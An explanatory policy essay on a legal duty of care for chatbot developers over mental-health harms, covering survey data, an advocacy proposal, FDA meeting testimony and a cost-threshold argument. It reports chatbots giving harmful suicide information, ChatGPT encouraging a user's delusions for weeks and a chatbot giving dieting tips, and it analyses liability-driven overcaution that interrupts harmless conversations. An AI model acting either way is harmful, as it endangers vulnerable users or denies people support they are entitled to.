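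In the Mental Health UK survey, 66% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These results are self-reported and have no comparison group, so they cannot establish whether chatbots do more good than harm overall. Even so, they show that emotional use is too common for developers to call it unforeseeable.

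### Should developers owe a duty of care?

A duty of care would require developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms, whatever purpose they declare. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to create such a duty for harms to minors, and to require companies to evaluate their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results. According to the group, no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them.

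Its main example is the companion company Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to its technology. A buyer might use the technology in a product with different characters and a younger audience. Under a duty of care, the buyer would have to consider what could go wrong in that product, even if its lawyers found that no regulated purpose had changed.

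Supporters also argue that companies can too easily abandon voluntary safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Lawsuits are an uncertain substitute because they come after the harm, and US courts have decided little about when developers are liable for what a chatbot writes. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' claims, which leaves the question of liability unresolved.

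One objection is cost. Several people at the FDA's meeting complained that existing regulation is expensive and slow. One of them, the head of a small software company, asked for lower fees and clearer requirements for evidence. A duty of care could burden such companies most, because testing for rare failures can take tens of thousands of conversations however few customers a product has. OpenAI could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of users.

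Stricter rules could also take away support from people who have no good alternative. Fewer than half of people aged 16 to 74 in England with symptoms of a common mental health condition receive medication or therapy. In a survey of more than 14,000 people about community mental health services, 42% said their mental health got worse while they waited for care. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued at the FDA's meeting that wellness products like Ash carry little risk and that existing rules are enough. Zuckerman, by contrast, called the line between wellness and treatment flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

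The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital support products, told the committee that self-guided tools work for people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who receive no other treatment. John Torous, a committee member, was concerned that many of the studies had compared the tools only with a waiting list or an inactive alternative. The finding is also about products designed for mental health, so it is weak evidence about what people would lose if general assistants became more cautious.

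Liability could make companies more cautious than is good for their users. If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for intervening is a 20% chance of danger. But if lawsuits make a company pay for the whole harm of a miss, while it bears only a tenth of the harm of a false alarm, perhaps through lost customers, its own threshold falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 4), or 2.4%. It would then interrupt many conversations that its users would be better off continuing.

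That is a reason to count needless interruptions as a failure of care too. Regulators could require companies to publish error rates for both distressed users and harmless conversations. Companies would still be unsure what counts as reasonable, since clinicians often disagree about the right reply. But a court could at least ask whether the company had tested the use it knew about, consulted qualified people and acted on what it found.

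The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation covers only minors, so it would leave adults unprotected. Sharon Maxwell, who received dieting tips from the chatbot Tessa, and Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged for three weeks, were both adults.
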